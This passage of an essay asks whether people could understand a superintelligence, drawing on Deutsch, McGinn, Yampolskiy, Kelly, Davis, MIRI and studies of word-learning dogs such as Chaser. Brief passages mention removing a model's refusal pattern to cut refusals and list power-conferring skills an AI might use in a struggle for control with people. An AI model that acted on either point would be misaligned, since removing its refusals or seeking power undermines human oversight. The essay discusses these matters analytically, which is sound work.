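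Aaronson's slow motion has the same problem. If a mind thinks ten thousand times as fast as a person, a person would need 27 years to go through the record of one day of its thinking at their own pace. In that time the mind would do another 270,000 years of thinking.

People could divide the reading. A thousand readers would have a million words each, which would take a little over eight working days to read. If each wrote a thousand-word summary, one person could read all the summaries in about the same time. But this only works if the summaries keep the important parts at a thousandth of the original length. If the plan depends on how a sentence in one reader's share relates to a sentence in another's, both readers may leave their sentence out.

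Deutsch accepts that people who know how to do something may still be unable to do it. Harris asked him to imagine two surgeons whose friend gets appendicitis on an island where everything has the consistency of soft cheese. Deutsch agreed that their knowledge might not be enough to save the friend, and he counted this as a restriction that the laws of physics impose on people at a particular time and place. Somebody who has a week to approve or reject a billion-word plan is in much the same position, even if a person with 23 free years could have understood it.

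Being able to understand something in principle still has some practical value, because it makes an explanation worth paying for. If the obstacle is time, people can hire more readers or ask the system for a simpler plan, even one that works slightly less well. Another year of study also gets them further, whereas a dog would understand the mortgage contract no better after another year with it.

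### Minds that cannot form the concept

Deutsch argues that any gap in understanding can be closed with enough time. The astronomer Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage that *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces, Deutsch replies that if Rees means speed and memory, computers can make up the difference. If Rees means that we are qualitatively unable to understand something, Deutsch takes him to be claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

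This argument is incomplete, because something might have an explanation that other minds can understand and we can't. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave an example in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). A person whose mental age stays at nine will never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. Nagel imagined a whole species like that. If its philosophers decided that nothing exists beyond what they can conceive, they would be wrong, and the electricity they couldn't understand would not be supernatural.

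Colin McGinn calls this condition cognitive closure. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he says a mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that property. He argues that human minds are closed to whatever links the brain to conscious experience. Introspection shows us experiences but not the brain, while studying the brain shows us only physical processes, and McGinn thinks no concept we could build from either source would capture the link. He still holds that the link is entirely natural, and that a mind of a different design might find it unremarkable.

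Noam Chomsky had already distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to make progress on, from mysteries, which they aren't. In *Reflections on Language* (1975) he connected this with how children learn. A child learns a language quickly from limited evidence because its mind is built to expect languages of a certain kind, but this also makes it bad at learning other kinds of systems. He has also given the example of rats, which can learn many mazes but not one where the correct route is to turn at every prime-numbered junction, and which have no way of knowing what they are missing.

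Deutsch has a partial answer to McGinn. In his conversation with Patel, he considered whether some beings might have special hardware for concepts that we lack. He argued that such hardware could only be another computer, so people could build a device that did the same job and connect it to their brains. That may be right, but McGinn's claim is about how human minds, as they are now, form concepts. Adding a part to the brain looks more like the chimpanzee's surgery than like learning.

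Nagel's example shows that cognitive closure is possible, but not that we have it. We know what his nine-year-olds are missing because we understand it ourselves, and nobody can point to what we might be missing in the same way. McGinn does name a candidate, consciousness, but our failure to explain it so far may only mean that it's difficult. People failed to explain heredity for thousands of years before they discovered DNA.

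Deutsch's best evidence is historical. Harris asked him to imagine a world of seven billion people, none of whom could begin to understand Turing's work. Deutsch replied that this was the real situation for nearly all of human existence. People had the brains to understand it, but their cultures prevented them from using those brains. Brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers later turned out to be capable of quantum physics, so a long failure to understand something is poor evidence that people never will. But the record of human understanding includes only what people have managed to understand, so it would look the same if there were many other things we can't.

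### Whether limits on proof are limits on explanation

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to establish the limit on human understanding with an argument closer to a proof. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it.

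In his example, an AI decides whether to approve a mortgage by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. Listing all hundred with their weights would be accurate, but nobody would learn much from it. If the AI mentions only the two most important facts, the explanation is clear but leaves out 98 others that affected the decision.

A short explanation that gives only the largest factors can be misleading. Suppose a bank weighs 100 facts about a loan applicant. The two largest count 10 and 8 points in the applicant's favour, and each of the other 98 counts 0.2 points against. The total is 18 minus 19.6, so the bank refuses the loan, although both facts in the short explanation were reasons to approve it. A better short explanation is that many small drawbacks outweighed two big advantages. This isn't 100 per cent accurate, but almost no explanation would meet Yampolskiy's standard, including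 a physicist's explanation of a cannonball's path that leaves out the individual molecules of air.

Yampolskiy supports the standard with a theorem about compression. There are eight sequences of three binary digits but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty sequence, so no scheme can give each of the eight its own shorter code. The same is true at every length. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the full record of how the AI reached them. But the theorem shows only that some sequences are incompressible, not that an AI's decisions are among them. A system that succeeds in the real world probably does so by finding patterns, and patterns make data compressible. The theorem also applies to every mind, so a superintelligence couldn't compress an incompressible decision either.

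Yampolskiy then describes the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision is correct. For example, a chess program could explain why it gave up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. Proofs can be arbitrarily complex, so he thinks the known limits on proof also apply to explanation.

The most famous of these limits doesn't help him. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and could be listed by a machine, some true statements can't be proved from it. This limit comes from the axioms, so a superintelligence that used the same ones couldn't prove those statements either. Deutsch also doubts that such limits prevent understanding. He told Patel that if the laws of physics included a function whose values nobody could work out, we couldn't make some predictions, but we could still understand the function's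 properties.

The limit on length carries over better. Some provable statements have no proof short enough for a person to read in a lifetime, though a faster mind might read one in an afternoon. If a chess move works only because each of ten million replies fails for its own reason, there may be no shorter explanation than going through them all. This is a real disadvantage for people, but like the billion-word problem, it is a limit of time and doesn't show that anyone lacks a concept.

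Most decisions cannot be proved correct. Nobody can prove that a borrower will repay, so a bank that explains its decision gives evidence and reasons. Even in mathematics, proving a claim is different from explaining it. In an interactive proof, a weak checker can become almost certain of a claim without learning why it holds, while a good diagram may make a result obvious before anyone has proved it.

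Yampolskiy also appeals to the levels of computing machines, where simpler machines can't recognise patterns that more complex ones can. Aaronson used the same levels to argue the opposite, and the two disagree about where people belong. Yampolskiy cites work that treats human computation in practice as much more restricted than a Turing machine. This is surely right for somebody working in their head, but less clear for somebody who has paper and a few years to work. He also mentions hypothetical machines more powerful than Turing's, but nobody has built one. His estimate that we can't grasp concepts requiring an IQ above 250 is also weak, because IQ compares people with each other and doesn't measure how hard a concept is.

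### Ideas nobody has had and ideas nobody could have

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) asks whether today's language models might already contain something that people can't conceive. It first sets aside a weaker possibility, that an AI may come up with a scientific idea human researchers were unlikely to think of. Once the AI has stated such an idea, researchers can test it and use it like any other. The paper focuses instead on cases where a model uses a distinction for which people have no adequate concept, and it calls the model's internal version of such a distinction a xeno-representation.

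A language model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in them. For example, one group found a pattern linked to refusing requests. When they removed it, the model refused much less often, and when they added it, the model refused more. Researchers could run the same tests on a pattern that nobody can name. They could record when it appears and what changes if they remove it, and still be unable to say what the model is distinguishing.

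Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that there is room for xeno-representations, because there are more possible properties than finite descriptions. The reasoning goes back to Georg Cantor. If every property of whole numbers that anyone could describe were put in a numbered list, the list would still be missing a property, the one a number has exactly when it lacks the property at its own place on the list. The number 5, for example, has the missing property only if it lacks the fifth property, so the two properties must differ, and the same is true for every other property on the list. But a superintelligence would also be limited to finite descriptions, so this doesn't show that it could think of something we can't. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models have xeno-representations.

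People can have "no adequate concept" of something today and still be able to learn one. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, where English normally uses one, but English speakers can easily learn the distinction. Nobody in 1400 had the concept of a gene, yet a child born then could presumably have learned it in a modern school. A representation that matches no human concept today might also be learnable. Deutsch would expect people to be able to learn all such representations, while McGinn would expect some to stay out of reach.

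Pierucci and colleagues describe a method that can serve as a partial test. A program translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, then tries to reconstruct the activity from the words alone. A poor reconstruction shows that the translation lost something, but the translation may have been bad, or the right word may not exist yet.

A better test would be to try to teach people the distinction. Researchers would pick a pattern that clearly affects what the model does, and show volunteers many examples where it is present and many where it is absent. The model could help by inventing words, diagrams or exercises. The volunteers would then sort 100 new examples, half of each kind. Someone guessing would get about 50 right, and would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting at least 65. To check that the volunteers weren't relying on a superficial clue, the researchers would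 also ask them to use the distinction on a different type of problem. If they could, the distinction was one that people could understand but hadn't thought of. Grandmasters have already learned some ideas this way from a chess program that plays better than they do.

If the volunteers failed but their scores rose slowly and steadily with more teaching, that would suggest they only needed more time, as Deutsch would predict. It would be evidence of closure if they were still guessing after years of practice with many different teachers, even though they had learned other equally complicated distinctions from the same model. They would be allowed to take notes, but not to use a meter that lit up whenever the pattern appeared, because then they would be doing no more than the mouse with its levers. Even a long run of failures wouldn't be conclusive, since the next teacher might succeed.

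## The case that minds cannot be ranked on one scale

Deutsch thinks minds have a highest level and people have already reached it. Other critics of the comparison with dogs deny that minds come in levels at all. The Guardian's *Will human minds still be special in an age of AI?* (2026) describes the view they reject, that intelligence is like height and AI is about to overtake us.

People can be ranked by height because height is a single measurement. Countries are harder to rank by size, because size can mean area or population. Canada has three times India's area, but India has over thirty times Canada's population, so neither is simply bigger. If minds are like countries in this respect, there are no single intelligence scores to subtract, so nobody can calculate that Einstein is almost as far below a superintelligence as everyone else is.

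### Kelly and the ladder of animals

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, goes furthest, claiming in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but most of its other abilities are weaker than ours.

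Kelly thinks the same is true of machines. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but nobody calls it superhuman, because people are better at so many other things. He expects engineers to invent many new kinds of thinking, much as they took inspiration from birds but invented a new kind of flying, with propellers on fixed wings.

He also compares the ladder of intelligence with the old idea of a ladder of evolution. All living species have been evolving for equally long, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. That is true, but we can't infer anything about their abilities from it, since bats and moles are also equally evolved and bats are much better at flying.

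More importantly, Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow. If intelligence has many dimensions, some pairs of minds can't be ranked, but others still can. Canada has more land and India has more people, so we can't say which is bigger, but India is bigger than Belgium in both area and population. Similarly, it may be impossible to say whether a parrot is cleverer than an octopus, but it's easy to say that a gorilla is cleverer than a clam.

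So Kelly also has to claim that no AI will be ahead of people in every way that matters, and he does, writing that "no one entity will do all we do better". He argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialised one. Two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, machines can outrun, outlift and outcut any human, but no single machine beats the average person at every physical task.

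The trade-off is real, but it is between general and specialised machines, not between machines and people. A general AI might lose at chess to a dedicated chess program and still beat every human player. It could also use the chess program. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that one person can learn only a small share of what people know how to do, and can't simply hand an ability to somebody else. It argues that an AI could, at least in theory, combine all of these abilities in one system. If it did, it would hardly matter whether we counted it as one entity or as a thousand specialised ones working together.

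Kelly admits he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence. But his opponents don't need one. They only need an AI that exceeds people in every kind of intelligence, as India exceeds Belgium in area, population and total economic output.

### Davis on what the risk argument assumes

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) makes a narrower objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single value, and even writes differential equations for its growth. Davis expects Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thinks the argument depends on it, especially where Bostrom predicts that AI will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

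Some things related to intelligence, such as processing speed, brain size and memory, can each be measured on a single scale. But nobody knows how these relate to intelligence across species, and they don't seem to explain much of the difference between people. If a new computer has ten times the memory of the old one, we can't conclude that a mind running on it would be ten times as intelligent, or even say what that would mean.

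Davis accepts Yudkowsky's point that Einstein and the village idiot are much closer to each other than either is to a mouse. He denies that this shows how long AI will take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thought processes everyone shares, because Einstein's are much rarer. The last stretch could therefore be slow even if it looks short on a diagram.

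Davis also questions whether more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular advantage. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to mice. Davis asks what would happen if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but have never taken charge of them.

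In its reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, says that Bostrom meant his equations only as illustrations and that a profile of many abilities could replace the single number. It adds that Bostrom makes the critics' point himself when he says we would have no idea what an AI with an IQ of 6,455 could do, since it might just have a set of tricks for solving test questions. MIRI also argues that the elephant is a poor guide because machines could differ from us in ways that no mammal differs from another, such as by thinking a million times faster.

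MIRI defends the use of vague quantities with the example of a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago who notices that writing lets people store good ideas and that good ideas lead to better ones. He predicts that society's "knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. No such single quantity exists, but his prediction would have been broadly right.

This is a good defence of predicting a direction, but the merchant couldn't have said whether the change would take fifty years or five thousand, or whether medicine would improve before shipbuilding. Davis's objection was mostly about timing, and there it still has force. MIRI itself treats it as an open question whether an AI that got better at programming would improve at everything else or its other abilities would lag far behind. Without a single scale, there is less reason to expect a sudden jump to superintelligence. But the comparison with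 dogs is about how we would compare with a superintelligence once it existed, so it would still apply if the system took a century to arrive.

### When one skill doesn't predict another

A single number for intelligence could still be useful if it predicted what a system could do. In people it often does, because someone who is good at one mental task is usually good at similar ones. For example, we can safely assume that someone who can do calculus can also add.

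In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that today's AI systems have a jagged profile, meaning that they are superhuman at some tasks and below human level at others, sometimes very similar ones. She describes a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. All the models did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals. Newer models may well get this one right, but Mitchell says such puzzling failures have persisted as the systems have improved.

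An average can hide this sort of weakness. Suppose one system makes mistakes at random on 5 per cent of questions, while another is always right on nineteen kinds of question and always wrong on the twentieth. Both score 95 per cent. If the first system made a mistake, a user who repeated the question several times would probably notice, because the answers would differ. The second would get the twentieth kind of question wrong every time, so a user who couldn't recognise that kind would have no warning. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses this problem and concludes that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar.

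Mitchell also describes a more radical view, held by some scholars, that a language model isn't an individual mind. They compare it to writing, the printing press or a library, which give people access to what others have learned. A library contains far more than any reader knows, but nobody would call it cleverer than its readers or try to rank the two on one scale. The comparison is reasonable for a system that people only consult, but less convincing for one that can pursue a goal through many steps on its own, which a library doesn't do.

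Jaggedness is a good reason not to give today's AI systems a single score. But Mitchell's evidence is about language models and how people have trained them so far, so it can't show that every future system will have the same problem.

### Choosing the weights

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that every way of reducing general intelligence to one number is arbitrary, and their argument would apply to any mind. They count a mind as more generally intelligent the more kinds of goal it can use information to reach, and the more kinds of environment it can do this in. To score a mind, somebody has to list the goals and environments and decide how much each of them counts. One way of doing this might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another that is about as plausible might give a very different result.

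People tend to compare minds using tasks that people are good at, such as language. If dolphins chose the tasks, they would presumably include finding things by echo, which people are very bad at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that we can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and that we don't usually think this makes us stupid.

The effect of the weights is easy to see with some invented scores out of 100 for three minds:

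| Mind | Language | Planning | Memory | Handling objects | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 95 | 20 | 61.25 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 50 | 80 | 65 | 59 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 99 | 90 | 92.25 | 95.1 |

If all four tasks count equally, B is ahead of A by 65 to 61.25. If language and memory have weights of 0.4 each and the other two tasks have weights of 0.1 each, A is ahead by 80 to 59. An employer looking for a translator might prefer the second set of weights, and one looking for a builder might prefer a third set that puts B further ahead than equal weights do. Neither employer has made a mistake, and no further fact about A and B would show which is really more intelligent.

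People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists account for this tendency with a general factor (*g*). But as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, a pattern among the members of one species doesn't show how to compare that species with something else. An AI may do well on IQ tests without having the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

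### Minds that come first however the tasks are weighted

C is ahead of both A and B under either set of weights, and would be under any other set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. It beats A by 5 points on language, 45 on planning, 4 on memory and 70 on handling objects. Its overall lead is a weighted average of those four numbers, so it can't be less than 4. By the same reasoning, C is always at least 10 points ahead of B. This is dominance, where one mind is at least as good as another at every task and better at some.

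Dominance doesn't need a unit. Changing the scale changes how far apart two minds are, which was a problem for Chalmers's definition of superintelligence. But if we replaced every memory score with its logarithm, C would still have the best memory. However, dominance shows only who is ahead, not by how much. C's 4-point lead over A in memory could be trivial or enormous, depending on what the points mean.

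Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the critics about ranking minds on one scale, and cite Davis in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is consistent with their view that AI could outclass people as people outclass chimpanzees.

People aren't better than chimpanzees at every mental task. A commenter on the online forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* said that a chimpanzee would probably be better than even an athletic man at working out a good path through the trees and at recognising some plants and fruits. If so, a score that gave enough weight to those skills would rank the chimpanzee first. But people still decide whether the forest stays standing, so that score would be a poor measure of who has the advantage.

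Definitions of superintelligence don't require a system to be ahead of humans in every domain. Bostrom's definition and the one in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) both refer to "virtually all" domains. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives the example of a hypothetical system that is ahead of humans in all but three of twenty domains. It contrasts this with a "savant", such as a pocket calculator, which is ahead in only one or a few.

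A few exceptions make less difference than one might expect. Suppose a fourth mind scored 99 on language, planning and memory but only 60 on handling objects, where B has 80. Its smallest lead over B is 29 points, on planning. Even if planning got all the weight not given to handling objects, the fourth mind would still come first unless handling objects made up more than about 59 per cent of the total. Someone could choose such weights, but would need a special reason.

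Yudkowsky and Soares need only a weaker claim than this. Their argument is about danger, so it only requires AI to be better than people at the tasks that confer power. MIRI, following Bostrom, lists strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection has less force here. There may be no correct way to weight tasks for intelligence in general, but hacking clearly matters more than painting watercolours in determining who would win a struggle for control.

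An AI might also tend to be strongest in the skills that matter most. MIRI reports that Bostrom expects a self-improving AI to learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, because engineering helps with almost any goal. This prediction is about systems that don't yet exist, but it is more plausible than expecting strengths and weaknesses to be spread evenly.

### Whether AI will keep its weaknesses

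The critics can still reply that AI will always have some weaknesses, including at important tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we will probably remain better at some things as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failures in ways that no human does. They expect more such systems, which they consider much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms us at virtually everything.

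Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that nobody notices, yet a program that labelled the original correctly gets the new version badly wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say this happens because the program processes images very differently from a human brain. They compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people but which nobody takes as proof that humans aren't intelligent.

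*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that many of AI's odd failures come from a few missing abilities, such as metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and cognitive flexibility. One of its examples is a chess endgame. According to the paper, a new model might get that endgame right, but similar failures would appear elsewhere if the underlying ability were still missing.

However, the specific failures that critics cite have not held up well. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A commenter then gave the same task to OpenAI's o3, which got it right. The piece also said that Gemini couldn't beat a Pokémon game, and had to be corrected because Gemini already had.

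*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests one reason why weaknesses might be fixable. The task had two layers. The lower layer worked out five sums from a board of records, and the upper layer needed only part of this information. A network that learned the upper layer picked up the part of the lower layer it needed, while the rest became harder to find in its internal activity. A network trained directly on the lower layer got it largely right, though not exactly. So some gaps may exist simply because training did not require the missing skill. The experiment is weak evidence about large systems, because the task was small and artificial and the network's patchy knowledge of the lower layer explained only some of its failures.

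AI therefore seems very likely to have some weakness, though any particular one may not last. Knowing only that some weakness exists is much less useful to people who want an advantage over a superintelligence than knowing which one will last. They would have to find the weakness, it would have to involve something important, and nobody could have fixed it before they needed it. The developers would be looking for it too, and so might the system itself.

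A jagged profile can also lie entirely above the human level, just as the Himalayas are jagged but entirely above sea level. One commenter on the forum post asks how long it will be before AI is vastly better than human experts at one task and "merely far above them" at another. Another commenter expects AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, and argues that a single line would then be good enough for a simple graph. The author still thinks a single line would describe the change badly. Both may be right, since a graph can show the correct order and still be misleading about everything else.

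### What is left of the comparison with dogs

People aren't better than dogs at everything either, since dogs have a far better sense of smell, but a dog still can't understand a mortgage. The comparison only requires one subject that the owner understands and that nobody could teach the dog. It doesn't require the owner to be better at everything or to score higher on some overall scale. A superintelligence might likewise understand subjects that nobody could teach people, even if people were better than it at a dozen other things.

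Critics of a single scale still allow that some minds could be hard for us to understand. Kelly's list of minds that might exist one day includes one that uses quantum computing and "whose logic is not understandable to us". Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we can fail to appreciate what it's doing. They give the example of octopuses, whose goals we find hard to understand because they live so differently from us. Few people would say that octopuses are above us on any scale, so a mind can apparently be hard to understand just because it is different.

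This problem is separate from the one in the comparison with dogs, and it may be easier to overcome. Biologists have learned more about octopuses without ever being able to ask one a question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI stranger than any animal, but they distinguish between acting like us and thinking like us. A language model that learned from human writing can seem familiar in conversation even if its internal workings are nothing like a brain's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite experiments which found that image recognition programs were responding consistently to features in the pictures that people can't see. The researchers worked out what the programs were doing without being able to see those features themselves.

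If minds cannot be ranked on one scale, we can conclude much less about the most capable people from the comparison with a dog. A genius's lead over other people could vary by subject. A great mathematician might follow an AI's new theorem when almost nobody else could, but be no better than most people at following its plans for a company. The mathematician would share any limit that came from the basic design of the human brain, but somebody would have to show that such a limit exists for the subject in question.

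A person might be unable to understand one part of what a superintelligence does and have no trouble dealing with it about another, so the conclusion that people couldn't interact meaningfully with it at all is also too broad. Customs officers work this way with sniffer dogs. The officers can't smell what the dog smells, and training wouldn't change that, but they can open a suitcase when the dog sits down next to it.

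## What dogs and apes understand of human speech and thought

Researchers have been testing how well dogs understand human speech for about a century. According to *Dogs can understand up to 215 words*, two psychologists reported in 1928 that a German shepherd named Fellow responded correctly to 68 words or phrases. Other researchers have tested apes, which are much more closely related to us. The results of these studies help show where communication between unequal minds fails, and whether the cleverest animals understand more than the rest.

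### The words an ordinary dog responds to

The psychologists Sophie Jacques and Catherine Reeve asked 165 dog owners which words their dogs responded to, using a list of 172 words modelled on a checklist that parents fill in about their infants (Dalhousie University, *Yes, your dog can understand what you're saying*, 2022). Owners reported between 15 and 215 words, with an average of 89. Commands such as "come" and "roll over" got the most responses.

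*Fido may know more than you think* (2021), a Dalhousie University study, warns that it measured only what owners believed about their dogs. Owners also give nonverbal cues, so a dog that runs to the door when it hears "walk" may be responding to someone reaching for the lead.

Other experiments removed some of these clues. Psychologists at the University of Sussex had 53 dogs listen to continuous speech in a flat voice. The dogs consistently looked towards their owners when a familiar phrase came up. Some owners have trained their dogs with soundboards, whose buttons play recorded words. *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?* tested words for food, play and going outside, and found that the dogs responded similarly whether their owner or a stranger pressed the button. So ordinary dogs recognise some words, rather than just reading their owners' behaviour.

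These words all tell a dog what to do or what is about to happen. The names of objects are much harder for most dogs. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)* describes a group of dogs that learned action commands but no object names in four months of training. It also reports tests of ordinary dogs that, according to their owners, knew some object names. Only one of these dogs scored above chance individually, though the group as a whole scored slightly above chance.

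Brain studies suggest that ordinary dogs get more from speech than their behaviour shows. *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills* reviews experiments in which dogs' brains responded differently to a familiar and an unfamiliar language, and in which dogs used the order of sounds to divide speech into parts. Neither ability requires knowing what the words mean, just as a traveller can recognise Hungarian and notice a repeated word without understanding it. Researchers in Budapest have also reported that dogs' brain activity changes when an owner names one toy and then shows them another. This is better evidence that dogs understand words, because the name seems to have made the dog expect a particular object. But a dog that expects a ball when it hears "ball" may still be unable to pick the ball out of a pile.

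### Rico, Bailey and Chaser

Rico, a border collie, could fetch more than 200 toys and balls by name, according to his owners. Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004), in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, divided 200 of them into sets of ten and laid out one set at a time in a separate room. The owner asked for two items from each set, and Rico couldn't see anyone while he chose. He fetched the right item 37 times out of 40, compared with about four expected from guessing.

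Kaminski and colleagues then put a new toy among seven familiar ones and had the owner ask for it by a name Rico had never heard. He brought the new toy in seven of ten sessions, apparently by exclusion, since the other toys already had names. Four weeks later he had to find the same toys again, each among four familiar toys and four he had never seen. He succeeded in three of six sessions, about as often as a three-year-old child. Kaminski and colleagues concluded that he was capable of fast mapping, or forming a rough idea of a word's meaning after hearing it once.

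However, Rico might not have remembered the names at all. He could rule out the familiar toys, whose names he knew, and four others he had never seen, so he could have chosen the right toy just by remembering that he had seen it before. Griebel and Oller (2012), in *Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier*, tested this explanation on Bailey, a twelve-year-old lap dog with 117 toys. She made only five mistakes in 97 trials when fetching toys she knew, and she passed the same tests as Rico. But when she had to choose between two toys whose names she had supposedly learned by exclusion, she failed repeatedly. Her failure doesn't clearly separate dogs from children, because in a similar experiment that Griebel and Oller cite, fewer than half of the children, aged two to four, got all the trials right.

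Chaser, another border collie, had far more training. Pilley and Reid taught her the names of 1,022 objects over three years, working with her for four or five hours a day (*Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents*, 2010). She took 145 tests with her trainer out of sight and got at least 18 out of 20 right in each. She was still learning as fast as ever when Pilley and Reid stopped the training, which they did only because they could no longer spare the time. Her memory for names she had worked out by exclusion was much worse. She remembered all eight immediately, five after ten minutes and one after a day, so she probably needed repetition to learn a name properly.

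The psychologist Paul Bloom had objected that when Rico heard "sock", he might have understood only "fetch the sock". Pilley and Reid answered this by combining three commands (take it, touch it with a paw, touch it with the nose) with the names of three toys. Chaser had never been given these commands for these toys, but she got all 14 trials right, covering all nine combinations. Guessing would have given her a one in nine chance on each trial. If she could do the same with all 1,022 of her named toys, she could follow 3,066 instructions without being taught each one separately.

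Combining an action with an object is a small part of what grammar does for people. Chaser's instructions always took that form, so they couldn't express something like "fetch the toy that the cat had yesterday". Bloom also pointed out that a child can use the word "sock" to say that there isn't one. Chaser's tests all required her to do something to an object that was there.

Chaser also learned three words for categories: "ball", "Frisbee" and "toy". The toys looked much like household objects that she wasn't allowed to play with, so Pilley and Reid suggest that she had grouped them by what she could do with them. But she may have used a simpler rule and chosen the objects she had handled before, which included every toy in the test and none of the other objects.

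### How rare these dogs are

Researchers now call dogs like these gifted word learners. *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence* identified 41 of them in nine countries. They knew between 5 and 86 toy names, with an average of 29, and 56 per cent were border collies. But most border collies don't have the talent. *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model* describes a training study in which seven border collies learned object names. Six of them were already known to have this ability. Another 18 border collies with no previous experience showed no measurable learning.

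Pilley thought training mattered more than talent. "Chaser is not special", he said in Scientific American's *Behind the scenes how a dog learned more than a thousand words*. Few dogs get four hours of lessons a day, so nobody knows what most of them could do with that much help. But gifted dogs learn names with much less training. In *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names*, Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2021) gave six of them a week to learn the names of six toys and another week to learn twelve. They typically succeeded just by playing with their owners. Two years later, five dogs still remembered between three and nine of twelve names, according to *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them* (Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza, 2024).

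Some of these dogs can also apply a word to things they have never seen. ELTE's *Dogs can extend word meanings to new objects based on function* (2025) reports an experiment in which ten gifted dogs learned words for toys they pulled and toys they fetched, and seven completed the whole procedure. The dogs then applied the words to new toys according to how they had used each one, regardless of what it looked like. This is better evidence of an abstract category than Chaser's success with "toy".

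According to Vetmeduni's *How dogs learn by overhearing*, ten gifted dogs heard the names of some new toys while their owners spoke to them, and the names of others while their owners talked to somebody else. Each name came up for only eight minutes in total, and seven of the dogs learned names both ways. Most could also learn a name when the owner showed them the toy, hid it in a bucket and only then named it. Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels*, compared the dogs' learning by overhearing with what children can do at 18 months.

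The comparison with toddlers is fair for this one skill, but children soon learn far more words than the dogs do and start using them themselves. According to Kaminski and colleagues, children learn roughly ten new words a day from about age two, and a high school graduate knows around 60,000.

### Whether the best dog is better placed

Some dogs can't learn a single toy name after months of training, while Chaser learned more than a thousand. In the notation used earlier, *h* − *m*, the distance from the typical individual to the most capable one, is very large for this skill. Someone who tested twenty ordinary dogs and concluded that dogs can't learn the names of objects would have been wrong.

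Chaser's talent wouldn't have helped her understand a mortgage, because mortgages are completely beyond both her and an ordinary dog. Exceptional individuals have an advantage only in subjects that they can understand and others can't. The evidence from dogs can't show whether a superintelligence's projects would include any subjects that only exceptional people could understand.

We also might not know in advance who the exceptional people were. *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs* mentions only one other known difference between gifted dogs and ordinary ones, which is that the gifted dogs are more playful. If nobody had tried to teach dogs the names of toys, the gifted dogs' talent would have gone unnoticed. Some people might likewise be unusually good at learning from a superintelligence, and they wouldn't necessarily be the ones with the most impressive degrees.

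### Kanzi

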